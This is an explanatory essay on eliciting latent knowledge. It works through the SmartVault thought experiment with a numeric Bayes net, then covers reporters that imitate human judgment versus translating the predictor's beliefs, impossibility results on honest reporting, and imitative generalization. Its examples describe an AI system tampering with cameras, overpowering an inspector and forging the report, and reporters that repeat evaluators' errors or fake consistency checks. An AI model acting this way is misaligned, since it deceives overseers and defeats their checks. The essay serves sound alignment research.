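# What to elicit from a trained model: its picture of one case or the general knowledge in its weights

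## What weights and activations hold

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting the knowledge held in a trained machine-learning model, including knowledge its overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a predictor, a model that has learned to forecast what a camera will record if someone carries out a given plan. Some plans tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. To forecast this footage correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering, but it outputs only the footage. The task is to build a reporter, which reads the predictor's internals and truthfully answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

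"What the model knows" includes both general knowledge and a picture of the present case. In training, the predictor learned how thieves, cameras and computer memory behave. While it processes a plan, it also works out what would happen in this vault under that plan. To a first approximation, the general knowledge is in the network's weights and the picture of the present case is in its activations.

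### Fixed numbers and fresh ones

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x might be a plan together with some video, or a piece of text. The symbol θ stands for the weights, also called parameters: a long list of numbers, billions of them in a large model, which training adjusts and which then stay the same for every input. The network works through x in layers. Write h₀ for the input in numerical form; layer l then computes

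h_l = g_l(h_{l−1}; θ_l)

and the last layer yields the output. The intermediate numbers h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. Change the input and the activations change with it, while the weights do not move. A language model makes one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, and it usually keeps activations from earlier tokens for use in later passes. Activations can therefore last as long as a conversation does.

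In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) also describe the customary division, in which activations represent the current or recent input and weights capture regularities among inputs, outputs and payoffs. They saw no good reason to have only two kinds of variable, and added "fast weights", which change more slowly than activations but much faster than ordinary weights and hold temporary memories of the recent past. Engineers chose the customary division and could choose a different one.

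### A vault in four variables

The roles of weights and activations are easy to see in a Bayes net, which Christiano and colleagues use as a simplified picture of a predictor. A Bayes net consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each variable that gives the probability of its values given its causes. Like weights, the tables stay the same from case to case. The net uses them to compute a new posterior for each case, which corresponds to activations and gives the probability of each hidden state of affairs given the evidence.

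Take four variables: the plan, tampering, the diamond and the camera. The numbers are invented, apart from a 49% risk that comes from an example in the ELK report. There, a plan has some innocuous-looking property X, such as repeated access to one location in memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and so begin an attack on the camera. The tables are these:

- The probability of tampering is 0.001 for an ordinary plan and 0.49 for a plan with memory pattern X.
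- After tampering, the diamond is gone with probability 0.9. Without tampering, it is gone with probability 0.02.
- After tampering, the camera always shows the diamond. Without tampering, it shows whatever is there.

Suppose that the camera shows the diamond. How likely is it that the diamond is gone? Without tampering an empty pedestal would appear as an empty pedestal, so a diamond that is both missing and visible requires tampering. Writing t for the probability of tampering,

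P(gone | shown) = 0.9t / (t + 0.98(1 − t)).

The numerator is the chance of tampering followed by loss. The denominator collects every way for the diamond to appear on screen: tampering, whatever became of the diamond, or no tampering and a diamond still in place. For the ordinary plan,

0.9 × 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.98 × 0.999) = 0.0009 / 0.98002 ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09%.

For the plan with X,

0.9 × 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.98 × 0.51) = 0.441 / 0.9898 ≈ 0.446, or 44.6%.

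The full posterior, given that the camera shows the diamond, looks like this:

| State of affairs | Ordinary plan | Plan with X |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, diamond gone | 0.09% | 44.55% |
| Tampering, diamond present | 0.01% | 4.95% |
| No tampering, diamond present | 99.90% | 50.50% |

Before any footage, the ordinary plan has a 2.1% chance of loss, and seeing the diamond cuts that by a factor of about 23, to about 0.09%. With X, seeing the diamond lowers the chance only from 45.1% to 44.6%, so the footage gives almost no reassurance. A person who watched the video without knowing what X does would still estimate about 0.09%. A reporter that answers as that person would (a human simulator) would make the same mistake, while one that converts the predictor's own posterior into an answer (a direct translator) would give 44.6%.

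The tables and the posterior can't replace each other. Someone with only the tables still needs to know which plan is being evaluated. The figure of 44.6% is enough to reject this plan, but it doesn't determine the tables, since a 44.1% risk of tampering after which the diamond always disappears would give the same figure. It also helps little in evaluating the next plan.

### Inference already done

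The activations come from x and θ. If the network is deterministic, meaning that it draws no random numbers along the way, anyone who holds the input and the weights can run the forward pass again and get exactly the same activations. In the language of information theory, for any fact Z about the world,

I(Z; h | x, θ) = 0,

where h stands for all the activations together and I measures how much they reveal about Z to someone who already has x and θ. They reveal nothing further. This can look like a reason not to bother with activations at all, and it would be one if computation cost nothing.

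The activations add the results of inference the model has already done. In the vault example, that inference takes only a few multiplications and a division, but the work grows quickly with the number of variables. A net with 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion possible combinations of values, and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Christiano and colleagues point out that it is easy to sample a random world from a Bayes net, by starting at the top and drawing each variable in turn, but potentially very hard to work backwards from an observation to what best explains it. Realistic predictors would approximate, and part of what they learn in training is how to do so.

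The ELK report by Christiano and colleagues calls for a model with added question-answering ability to run in about the same time as the original and to take a similar amount of computation to train. If the reporter, the part that answers questions, were small and received only the input and the weights, it would have to redo the predictor's inference before it could answer. In the report's baseline design, the reporter is instead a second output "head" on the predictor's network, so it shares the computation that works out what is going on and only has to turn the result into an answer.

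That last step may still take a lot of computation, because the predictor does its inference in its own format, which need not be a human one. For example, it might represent what is at each position in space, and the reporter would then have to search the positions for a diamond before giving its location. The translation could be much harder if the predictor's concepts are far from human ones.

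The vault example also shows that a predictor's activations might contain the 49.5% chance of tampering but no estimate of whether the diamond was lost. The denominator above is the probability that the camera shows the diamond, and it does not include the figure 0.9, because after tampering the footage looks the same whether or not the thief succeeds. A predictor trained only on such footage would need to track tampering but would gain nothing from tracking the diamond afterwards. The ELK report's informal criteria for knowledge support the same conclusion. They include having a feature of the model's computation that is robustly correlated with the fact and that lowers the model's error on this particular input because of that correlation. Tampering would meet this criterion, but the fate of the diamond would meet it only if some later frame or other sensor depended on it.

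### Posteriors in real networks

Christiano and colleagues expect a real model to be a mixture of heuristics and methods, with something like Bayesian inference as one ingredient, rather than a single tidy Bayes net. Experiments with transformers, the architecture behind current language models, provide some evidence of such inference. Most use a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol at each step. The best possible forecast of the next symbol requires a posterior over the hidden states. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) builds on a result by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on a process with three hidden states and found that final-layer activations encode distributions close to the Bayesian ones. The encoding is linear, so a weighted sum of activations is enough to read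 it.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more lifelike version of the test, in which a hidden variable with eight states governs text that looks ordinary. A linear regression from a model's activations to the posterior of an ideal observer recovered a noisier version of that posterior. The fit was worse, by about 0.08 in R² (the share of variance that the regression accounts for), for a control model that had seen the eight states just as often but had not learned how one state constrains the next. The paper attributes the gap to this transition rule. If that is right, a general rule in the trained model's weights sharpens the estimate of the present case in its activations.

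*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) shows where in the forward pass the inference happens. Each of its very small models has a single working attention layer, which brings information from different tokens together. Right after that layer, the observed tokens combine as a weighted sum, and one direction in the activations tracks which value of a hidden common cause the evidence favours. A reporter that read the activations before that point would get evidence that had not yet been combined.

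*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports the same effect in a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters. As the model reads sequences in its prompt, a linear readout of its activations recovers posteriors for 40 hidden Markov models. For most of these processes, the activations also held more information than short-range correlations between neighbouring symbols could supply. All these experiments used artificial processes for which the experimenters could calculate the correct posterior. Nobody can do that for a burglary, so the experiments make it plausible that a predictor's activations contain something like the 44.6%, but they don't show how to find it.

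### Content is one question, location another

General knowledge is usually in a model's weights and case-specific knowledge in its activations, but sometimes weights hold case-specific knowledge and activations hold general knowledge.

| | In the activations | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **About one situation** | The 44.6% chance that the diamond is gone, for this plan and this footage | One particular burglary, memorised because news reports of it recurred in the training text |
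| **General** | A rule that the model has just read in its context: "in this building, pattern X comes before camera faults" | The 49% risk of tampering that goes with X; the fact that Paris is the capital of France |

The context is the text and other input that a model receives for the present task. A rule stated there is as general as any other and would apply to a thousand plans, yet the weights are the same after the model has read it as before. Models can also infer a rule from examples in the context, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives the mathematics for one form of this. Suppose that a transformer has learned K tasks, each with its own probabilities for what follows a given symbol. After t symbols, the ideal forecast is

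q_{t+1} = Σₖ α_{t,k} p_{k,s_t},

where s_t is the current symbol, p_{k,s_t} is what task k predicts after it, and α_{t,k} is the posterior probability that task k is the one in force. The paper proves that once the activations contain the α values in a suitable form, two further transformer blocks are enough to approximate the forecast. This is a mixed case. The activations settle which rule applies, and the rules themselves are in the weights. A rule that the model had never met in training would have to come from the context entirely.

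The memorised burglary shows that a network's weights hold one-off stories as well as general laws, which matters to anyone hoping to extract the laws. Someone reading activations would find the burglary only when an input called it up. The location of a piece of knowledge therefore determines which tools can reach it, though the questions it can answer depend on its subject. That location can change, because text from a model's context can later become training data.

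### Occurrent and dispositional belief

Philosophers of mind draw a distinction that looks much the same, between occurrent and dispositional beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous. He has this belief occurrently on the rare occasions when the thought comes to the front of his mind, and dispositionally the rest of the time, just as salt is soluble while it sits in the jar. On a common picture, a dispositional belief is a representation in memory, and it becomes occurrent when the person retrieves it for use in reasoning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this in terms of working memory, and adds that some stored beliefs are easier to retrieve than others and that different prompts bring up different ones.

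The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies the distinction to AI systems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He wants researchers to explain these systems by their propositional attitudes, such as believing, desiring or assigning a probability to the proposition that it is hot outside. He suggests that a neural network's activations would encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights the dispositional ones, but he says this only in two parentheses and does not argue for it. To sidestep the dispute over whether AI systems have minds, he also allows for "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat has a goal and a representation of the temperature.

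Chalmers's central challenge is thought logging, which means building a system that takes the computational facts about an AI system and lists its attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, then a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The corresponding line for the vault would be "judgment, credence 0.446: the diamond is gone". Thought logging requires more than ELK in one respect, because the log should also contain propositions that nobody thought to ask about. A complete log is probably impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One remedy he considers is to log only occurrent attitudes, which in his mapping would mean reading activations, not weights.

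Chalmers insists that a log must name the attitude as well as the proposition. When a predictor evaluates a plan that nobody has carried out, its activations may represent "the diamond is gone" as a supposition about what would follow. The same content could also be a judgment about the vault's current state, or a goal. An overseer whose device detected only the content would not know which. Chalmers thinks current methods fall short of what a log would need. Linear classifiers can read the state of the board from the activations of a network that plays Othello. Altering those activations to match a different board changes the network's moves accordingly, which is good evidence that the network uses what the classifier reads. But each classifier covers one proposition chosen in advance, needs examples whose truth is already known, and does not obviously extend from beliefs to goals.

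### Where the analogy fails

Harry's thought about plaid ties has the same content in storage and in use. The predictor's 44.6%, however, was never stored. Its tables contain 0.49, 0.9 and 0.02, and it computes the posterior from them for a plan it may never have processed before. "Paris is the capital of France" fits the picture of storage and retrieval well enough, but a judgment about one complicated plan mostly does not, and ELK was posed to extract judgments of this kind. Searching the weights for a stored belief that this diamond is gone would fail because the belief does not exist until the forward pass creates it.

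The weights need not contain general beliefs as separate items either. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, but surely has no separate record of each belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such beliefs implicit. It also describes a harder case, in which a chess computer's programmed strategies almost always lead it to bring its queen out early, although no line of the program states or quickly implies that instruction. A trained network could have many such tendencies, and reading them from the weights would require predicting how the whole network behaves.

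Some philosophers hold that belief is just such a pattern of behaviour and reaction, whatever is going on inside. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on such views, a range of artificial systems could have beliefs. But then the disposition belongs to the system as a whole. A model that has read a rule in its context is disposed to apply it whenever a suitable question comes up in the rest of the conversation. That is a dispositional belief by any ordinary standard, and it depends on activations as much as on weights.

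Judgments and standing beliefs can also disagree. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely avow the intellectual equality of the races yet often act as if they did not believe it. He treats these as cases in which the occurrent judgment departs from the dispositional belief, and the person is somewhere "in between" believing and not believing. Chalmers suggests the same description for language models whose verdict on a question changes with the wording of the prompt. He also reports that after researchers altered one network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Yet the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not bring out the Eiffel Tower, as it normally would from a person who believed the tower was in Rome.

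Even a stable answer doesn't show how far new evidence would move it. Two people may both put the chance of heads at 70%, one after ten tosses of a coin and the other after a thousand, but ten tails in a row will move the first person's estimate much more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests this in language models by tracking an estimate as new evidence arrives. When the researchers told a model a rate, its resistance to later evidence depended on the wording of the question: under one wording no evidence moved the estimate, and under another the rate counted for as much as 54 observations, although the correct Bayesian answer to both questions was the same. A reporter that reads 44.6% from the activations gives us the predictor's current estimate, but we would have to find out separately how far that estimate would shift if a guard walked into the vault and looked.

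## Approving one plan: the SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues set their problem in an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It houses a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators, which are the locks, motors and other moving parts that can stop a thief. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the actuators, so they leave that to an AI system. The system considers many sequences of actions. For each one, a predictor uses the footage so far and the proposed actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. Another model, trained to imitate people's judgments of how good such footage looks, scores each prediction, and the system carries out the sequence with the highest score.

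Some sequences are simple enough for people to follow, but others are far too complicated, and the owners can judge those only by the predicted footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, can then score as well as one that keeps the thief out.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues consider them a sensible precaution but don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat all the cameras, and the owners would be in an arms race with their own security system. Even a person who walks in to check is only one more sensor, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

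The proposed alternative is to ask the predictor, for each plan, whether the footage shows what is really in the room, and to reject the plan if the answer is no.

### A second head for questions

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues write the design out in pseudocode, with a variational autoencoder as the predictor. This kind of model describes each case by a hidden list of numbers, z, which here stands for what happens in the building. Write b for the footage before the plan, a for the actions and c for the footage afterwards. The predictor has three parts, which share the weights θ:

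- The forecast p(z | b, a) gives the probability of each course of events before anyone knows the outcome.
- The posterior q(z | b, a, c) gives the same probabilities once the later footage has come in.
- The decoder p(c | z) gives the footage to expect if events z take place.

Training lowers the following loss over many recorded cases:

loss = KL(q(z | b, a, c) ‖ p(z | b, a)) − log p(c | z), with z drawn from q.

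KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This term is large when the later footage requires a big revision of the forecast. The other term is large when the events in z explain the footage badly. The pseudocode draws z from the forecast, which is probably a slip, because Christiano and colleagues call this the standard variational bound, which draws z from the posterior. The model computes a new z for each plan.

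The reporter is another function, reporter(question, z), with its own weights. To train it, a person looks at the footage and actions from a recorded case and asks a question that people can answer with confidence. The model samples a z from its posterior, the reporter uses that z to answer the question, and the person scores the answer, with a loss of zero for a good one. The owners could get enough cases that people understand by letting a weak AI run the vault, because any tampering would then be clumsy and obvious.

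The owners must approve a plan before anyone carries it out, so there is no later footage and z must come from the forecast. Each draw of z is one complete story, and the reporter's answer is about that story alone, so estimating a probability takes many draws. Of 1,000 stories drawn for the plan with memory pattern X in the four-variable example, about 990 would show the diamond on screen, and the diamond would be gone in about 441 of those, which is the 44.6% from the Bayes net.

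### Two reporters with the same score

A reporter can do well in training in at least two ways. Christiano and colleagues write both out in code for a toy world, the Game of Life, which is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes by three simple rules. The predictor has learned the rules and assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid. The people in the example see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain changes in these counts in terms of objects, such as a "D" that moves diagonally.

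Suppose that someone asks how likely it is that a D will be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up a D, goes through the possible histories, and adds up the probabilities of those in which the pattern is there at that time:

answer = Σ_w P(w) · [1 if history w has the pattern there, otherwise 0].

The human simulator goes through the same histories, but takes from each only the counts that people would see. It then works out what a person would infer from those counts, and averages the results:

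answer = Σ_w P(w) · P_H(a D is there | the counts in w),

where P_H is the person's probability. In the vault, for the plan with X, the direct translator's sum gives a 45.1% chance that the diamond will be lost. A human simulator that models someone unaware of what X does gives 1.1%, nearly all of it from the few stories in which the pedestal is visibly empty. For the ordinary plan both reporters give 2.1%. With the human simulator in place, then, the plan with X looks like the safer of the two, and a search for safe plans would favour it.

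The human simulator reasons about footage as people do, so it is right wherever people are right. It needs no wish to deceive anyone. In training, people only ask questions they can answer, so the two reporters get the same score. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

Harder training cases help only up to a point. The owners could have one person operate the vault to fool the others, and let this operator supply the answers. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits one of them, while the observers check only three others and find nothing. A reporter that simulates those observers loses points, but a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred flaws loses none, and it still reasons entirely with human ideas.

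### Rejecting a plan without understanding it

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the SmartVault finds a plan that exploits a fact about transistors unknown to human science. Under conditions that look harmless to people, the plan corrupts the computer's memory and gains control of the camera. Even the thorough human simulator fails to report the tampering, because checking for known flaws can't reveal an unknown one. The direct translator reports it, because the predictor had to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly.

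When the owners hear that the diamond is gone, they can reject the plan without learning anything about transistors. Elementary decision theory supports this. The expected value of a plan a is

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) U(s),

where s runs over the outcomes that the owners care about and U(s) is the value of each. The predictor's general knowledge enters the sum only through P(s | a). Once the owners have those probabilities for this plan, an explanation of the physics cannot change the decision. Say that keeping the diamond is worth 1, losing it costs 20, and doing nothing is worth 0. The owners should then approve any plan whose chance of loss is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The ordinary plan passes at 2.1% and the plan with X fails at 45.1%, whoever does or doesn't understand X.

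If the owners had to understand the attack before they could approve the plan, they might wait a very long time. AlphaFold, for example, is a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano and colleagues find it very plausible that a more powerful successor would cost much more to train if it also had to explain why a protein folds as it does.

However, a rejection doesn't show the owners how to repair the camera, and they have to repeat their questions for every new plan, even one that exploits the same flaw as an earlier plan. This is tolerable if the questioning is automated, but it would be a poor basis for designing a better vault.

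### When the predictor knows

A reporter can only withhold what the predictor knows, so the argument needs some account of knowing. Christiano and colleagues list informal features that together make a convincing case that a model knows something, but they don't define knowing, and they leave the final verdict to human judgment. Several of the features concern the question, which should be about something definite in the world, with observable effects that people roughly understand, and should have rival answers that are very different from each other. The model should also have mastered the words people use for the subject, and its best output should depend on the answer.

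Two more features concern the model's computation. I will call them the general criterion and the case criterion.

The general criterion is that some feature of the computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation lowers the model's loss. The case criterion is that "on input x in particular" the model's output gets a much lower loss than it would have if the other answer had been right, and the same feature is responsible.

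An invented example shows how the two criteria work together. A thief has certainly taken the diamond, but it is unknown whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The screen shows a diamond if there was tampering and an empty pedestal if there wasn't. A predictor with a good internal feature for tampering gives a probability of 0.95 that the screen will show a diamond. Its loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually appears. There was tampering, so the loss is 0.07 bits, whereas without tampering it would have been 4.3 bits. Both criteria hold because the forecast was in effect a prediction of tampering, and the feature produced that prediction.

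The general criterion isn't enough without the case criterion. The same predictor could be given a plan in which no thief comes and the diamond stays put, but which involves an odd kind of tampering that the feature doesn't detect. The screen shows a diamond with or without the tampering, so the loss is the same either way. The general criterion still holds, because it describes how the feature behaves over many inputs. By that criterion alone, the predictor would count as knowing about this tampering, and a reporter that didn't mention it would count as dishonest, even though the predictor didn't detect it.

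Dropping the general criterion instead would count lucky guesses as knowledge. A crude predictor might forecast a diamond with probability 0.95 whatever the input, because its training footage nearly always showed one. In the burglary, its loss would also be 0.07 bits instead of 4.3, even though nothing inside it responds to tampering. On this account, a model knows about one case when it has a general ability and applies it to that case, so showing only the ability or only success on the case is not enough.

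The case criterion also affects what the owners should ask. The predictor's picture of the case may include the tampering but not what happened to the diamond, so it is safer to ask whether the camera shows what is in the room.

### Knowing what to ask

People who have never heard of the transistor flaw can't ask about it. Christiano and colleagues ask about the causal history of the footage instead, which doesn't require first getting any of the predictor's general knowledge, even a list of dangers. The owners already have an ordinary story in mind: the diamond stayed on its pedestal, and a working camera recorded it. But the footage might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. Any people on screen might be automata, or actors who have learned to look happy. Each of these contradicts the ordinary story, so one question about that story covers them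 all.

The same point applies if someone removes a chair at 7:05 and puts an identical one in its place. Whatever method the person used, it is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Christiano and colleagues require only that the reporter not endorse this false explanation. The reporter need not describe the method, and they would even accept the answer that the resemblance came about by chance.

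The owners therefore do need general knowledge to ask good questions, but they already know how cameras, chairs and diamonds normally behave. This reply is weaker when the damage is somewhere they haven't thought to look. A plan could protect the diamond but poison the neighbours' well, and no question about the camera would reveal that. The proposal for such cases is to ask about basic, immediate matters, such as whether a person will be fed and safe over the next 24 hours, and to leave the larger questions to people in the future, who will have had longer to think. AI assistants could also help by debating a plan and pointing out what is worth asking, though the owners would then depend on the assistants' general knowledge as well as their own.

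### Harms that people have no concept for

All this concerns narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers, so it misses some harms. Christiano and colleagues imagine that Bob's neurons are full of tiny machines. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because the machines swayed his choice. A reporter that attributes this to randomness passes the narrow test, since people have no better account of how anyone picks a number. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine in his hollowed-out brain produces "Paris", a good reporter must not say that he answered from what he learned at school. People do have an account of how someone recalls a capital, and the machine makes that account false.

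An attacker could exploit this gap. In another of their examples, a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. No step along the way looks wrong to the viewer, before or after. Narrow elicitation can distinguish people who are safe for obscure reasons from people who are dead but appear happy on camera, but it can't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works by unfamiliar means.

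The suggested remedy is to compare many possible futures. Before seeing any of them, the viewer has no strong preference between this advertisement and a thousand others. If the model can predict what the viewer would value after seeing each one, nearly all the predicted viewers will think a world of paperclips is a bad outcome, and only the one who saw the advertisement the marketer chose will disagree. Manipulation of this kind is rare unless someone selects for it, so that viewer's judgment is suspect even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

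Christiano and colleagues call this their current best guess and point to serious difficulties. The model must also consider what an adversary might have done differently, and answering such questions may take more than a solution to ELK. The majority can also be wrong. If people slowly lost their minds in most mixtures of gases and stayed sane only in ordinary air, a simple vote over possible atmospheres would favour the people who had lost their minds. Christiano and colleagues would let other arguments override the vote, for instance that ordinary air is closest to the conditions people are adapted to.

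The objection shows that answers about one plan are not always enough. Each predicted future is a single case, and each question about it is narrow, but comparing the futures shows that this advertisement changes what people value, a fact that no single future contains. Similarly, a medical trial can show that a drug causes harm without showing how. The owners can learn something general this way without reading it from the weights, but they have to look well beyond the plan they are considering.

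### The translation is general

The owners can't understand the numbers in z until the reporter converts them into human terms. The conversion is the same for every plan, and training has to build it into the reporter's weights. So the method still depends on general knowledge of how the predictor's concepts relate to human ones.

The owners can use this knowledge without having it themselves, but they need grounds for trusting the translation. Christiano and colleagues have no complete answer for this. They admit that they can't say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their rough idea is that the predictor's variables and human concepts both correspond to reality, and that a translation joins the two correspondences. Translation may be very hard if the predictor's concepts are too foreign, a problem known as ontology mismatch.

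"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes several ways to make training favour the direct translator. One is to penalise complex reporters, in the hope that the direct translator's dictionary is simpler than the human simulator's whole model of human reasoning. The Game of Life is a counterexample. The dictionary entry for an object has to specify all its cells, so it grows in proportion to the object, while the rules by which people expect objects to behave grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the human simulator is the simpler reporter.

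Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The theft comes before the footage that might reveal it, so a direct translator could answer from early results, while a human simulator would need the later results about the footage. But if a robber first tampers with the camera so that no theft can be detected, and then decides whether to steal, the penalty favours the human simulator, because what people will believe is settled before whether a theft takes place.

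Consistency across cases looks more promising. In the example that gave the 49% figure, a plan with X leads to tampering 49% of the time, and the vault stops the thief only 1% of the time. People who don't understand X put each chance at 1%. A human simulator sees a diamond on screen in half of the cases and treats tampering and success as equally likely explanations, so it reports tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in 25%. It reports both together in only 0.5%, although independent events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6%. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, with no such link between them. Only the pattern over many answers exposes the human simulator. A more sophisticated reporter could fake the right pattern, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any check would make faking it harder than translating.

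If they had to act without a solution, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. This suits plan approval because losing one plan to a false alarm is better than missing tampering and possibly losing the diamond. It works only if at least one reporter detects the problem and nobody has trained the reporters simply to raise alarms.

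### What perfect feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the worry about the human simulator into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decision and for the reward that it receives. The decision here is an answer to a question about some variable Y, such as whether a piece of code is correct. One diagram describes the world as it is, and another, M^A, describes the world as the agent represents it. An answer is truthful if it gives the real value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value y that is most probable by the agent's own model, given its observations o:

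Pr_{M^A}(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_{M^A}(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ.

A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes repeat a wrong call, and is then honest but not truthful.

In training, an evaluator rewards the agent whenever its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, which is like the human simulator except that the evaluator need not be human. The theorems are about robustly capable agents, which choose the highest-scoring policy under every shift in circumstances that the theorem considers. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This result requires some technical conditions, including that the agent's answer affects only its reward.

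The main result concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares a reward for giving the most probable truth with a reward for matching the evaluator. Because the evaluator is always right in training, the same policies are optimal there under both rewards. An evaluation simulator, an agent that tries to match the evaluator everywhere, therefore gets a perfect score in training and then repeats the evaluator's mistakes on harder cases. For example, an engineer might label simple code without a mistake but miss a subtle flaw in code written to mislead. If the training strategy does not favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

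The argument depends mostly on that indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. It follows almost immediately that the strategy may output the bad one. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it doesn't exclude a strategy that favours honest agents through a complexity penalty, or one that bases its feedback on the model's internals, which they recommend for further study. But it does show that perfect labels would not be enough on their own, even if the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so that ontology mismatch never arises.

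In this framework, beliefs are case-specific. The honest answer is a posterior for one situation, given the observations o. The agent computes that posterior from its general knowledge, the model M^A, which it never has to report. Friedl and colleagues restrict questions to the values of variables and leave questions about causal structure for later work. So the owners could ask whether there is tampering under this plan, but not whether pattern X causes tampering.

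The owners would also have to ask for probabilities, not just yes-or-no answers. For the plan with X, if the predicted footage shows the diamond, the chance of tampering is 49.5% and the chance that the diamond is gone is 44.6%. Both are below one half, so an agent that is honest in this sense gives its best guesses, that nobody has tampered with the camera and that the diamond is in place. Owners who heard only those answers would approve the plan despite the high chance of losing the diamond. Friedl and colleagues note that a question about degrees of belief would need a different definition of honesty, and the owners need that definition when deciding whether to approve a plan.

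## Extracting general knowledge as readable text: imitative generalization

The owners of the SmartVault can reject a plan with memory pattern X without knowing what X does. If they knew that X corrupts the camera, they could judge the next such plan themselves and perhaps fix the camera. The predictor holds this fact in its weights, where nobody can read it, but the recorded cases it trained on also contain evidence for it. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano proposed searching for a written account of the world that helps people predict such records. The idea was later named imitative generalization, because people work out what the account implies for new cases and a model imitates them.

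Christiano was worried about how neural networks generalise. Many different functions fit the same training data, and training settles on one for incidental reasons, such as having small weights or being easy to find by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step. This preference acts as a prior, a ranking of hypotheses by plausibility before any data come in. Christiano calls this prior "somewhat strange" and thinks it leads to beliefs far from those a person would form from the same data, so he wanted to use the human prior instead.

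### The objective

Let D be the records, a set of pairs (x, y). For the vault, x is a plan with the footage before it, and y is what the camera showed afterwards. Let D\* be a set of new plans whose outcomes nobody knows yet. There may be billions of records, far too many for a person to learn from, but a person can read a few pages of background material, Z. (This Z has nothing to do with z, the hidden list of numbers in the vault's predictor.) People then make two kinds of judgment:

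- Prior(Z) is the probability they give to Z on its face, before seeing the records.
- P_H(y | x, Z) is the probability they give to outcome y in case x if they take Z as true.

The search looks for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ_{(x,y) in D} log P_H(y | x, Z).

By Bayes' rule, this sum is the logarithm of Z's posterior probability, up to a constant. People only have to consider one case at a time, because the sum combines the evidence from all the cases. They still couldn't make billions of forecasts for every draft of Z, so a model f(y | x, Z) learns to imitate them and makes the forecasts instead. The model trains alongside the search, on the current draft of Z and questions from both D and D\*.

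In the comments on the post, Charlie Steiner asked what would stop f from learning facts about the data, so that Z would add little. Christiano replied that f is trained only to match what a person would predict, so a fact about the world can raise the score only if it is in Z and changes that person's prediction.

### Twenty plans with pattern X

Suppose that the records include 20 plans with X, and that the camera failed in 10 of them. Someone who knows nothing about X expects a failure 1% of the time, and scores

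10 ln 0.01 + 10 ln 0.99 ≈ −46.2 nats,

where a nat is the unit of natural logarithms. Someone who has read "X corrupts the camera half the time" scores

20 ln 0.5 ≈ −13.9 nats.

The statement improves the predictions by 32.3 nats. Suppose people find it far-fetched and give it a prior probability of about 1 in 3.3 million, which is a penalty of 15 nats. The total is then −28.9, still well above the −46.2 without the statement, so the search adopts it. This depends on the amount of data. Each plan contributes about 1.6 nats, so five failures in 10 plans would have been enough, but four in 8 would not.

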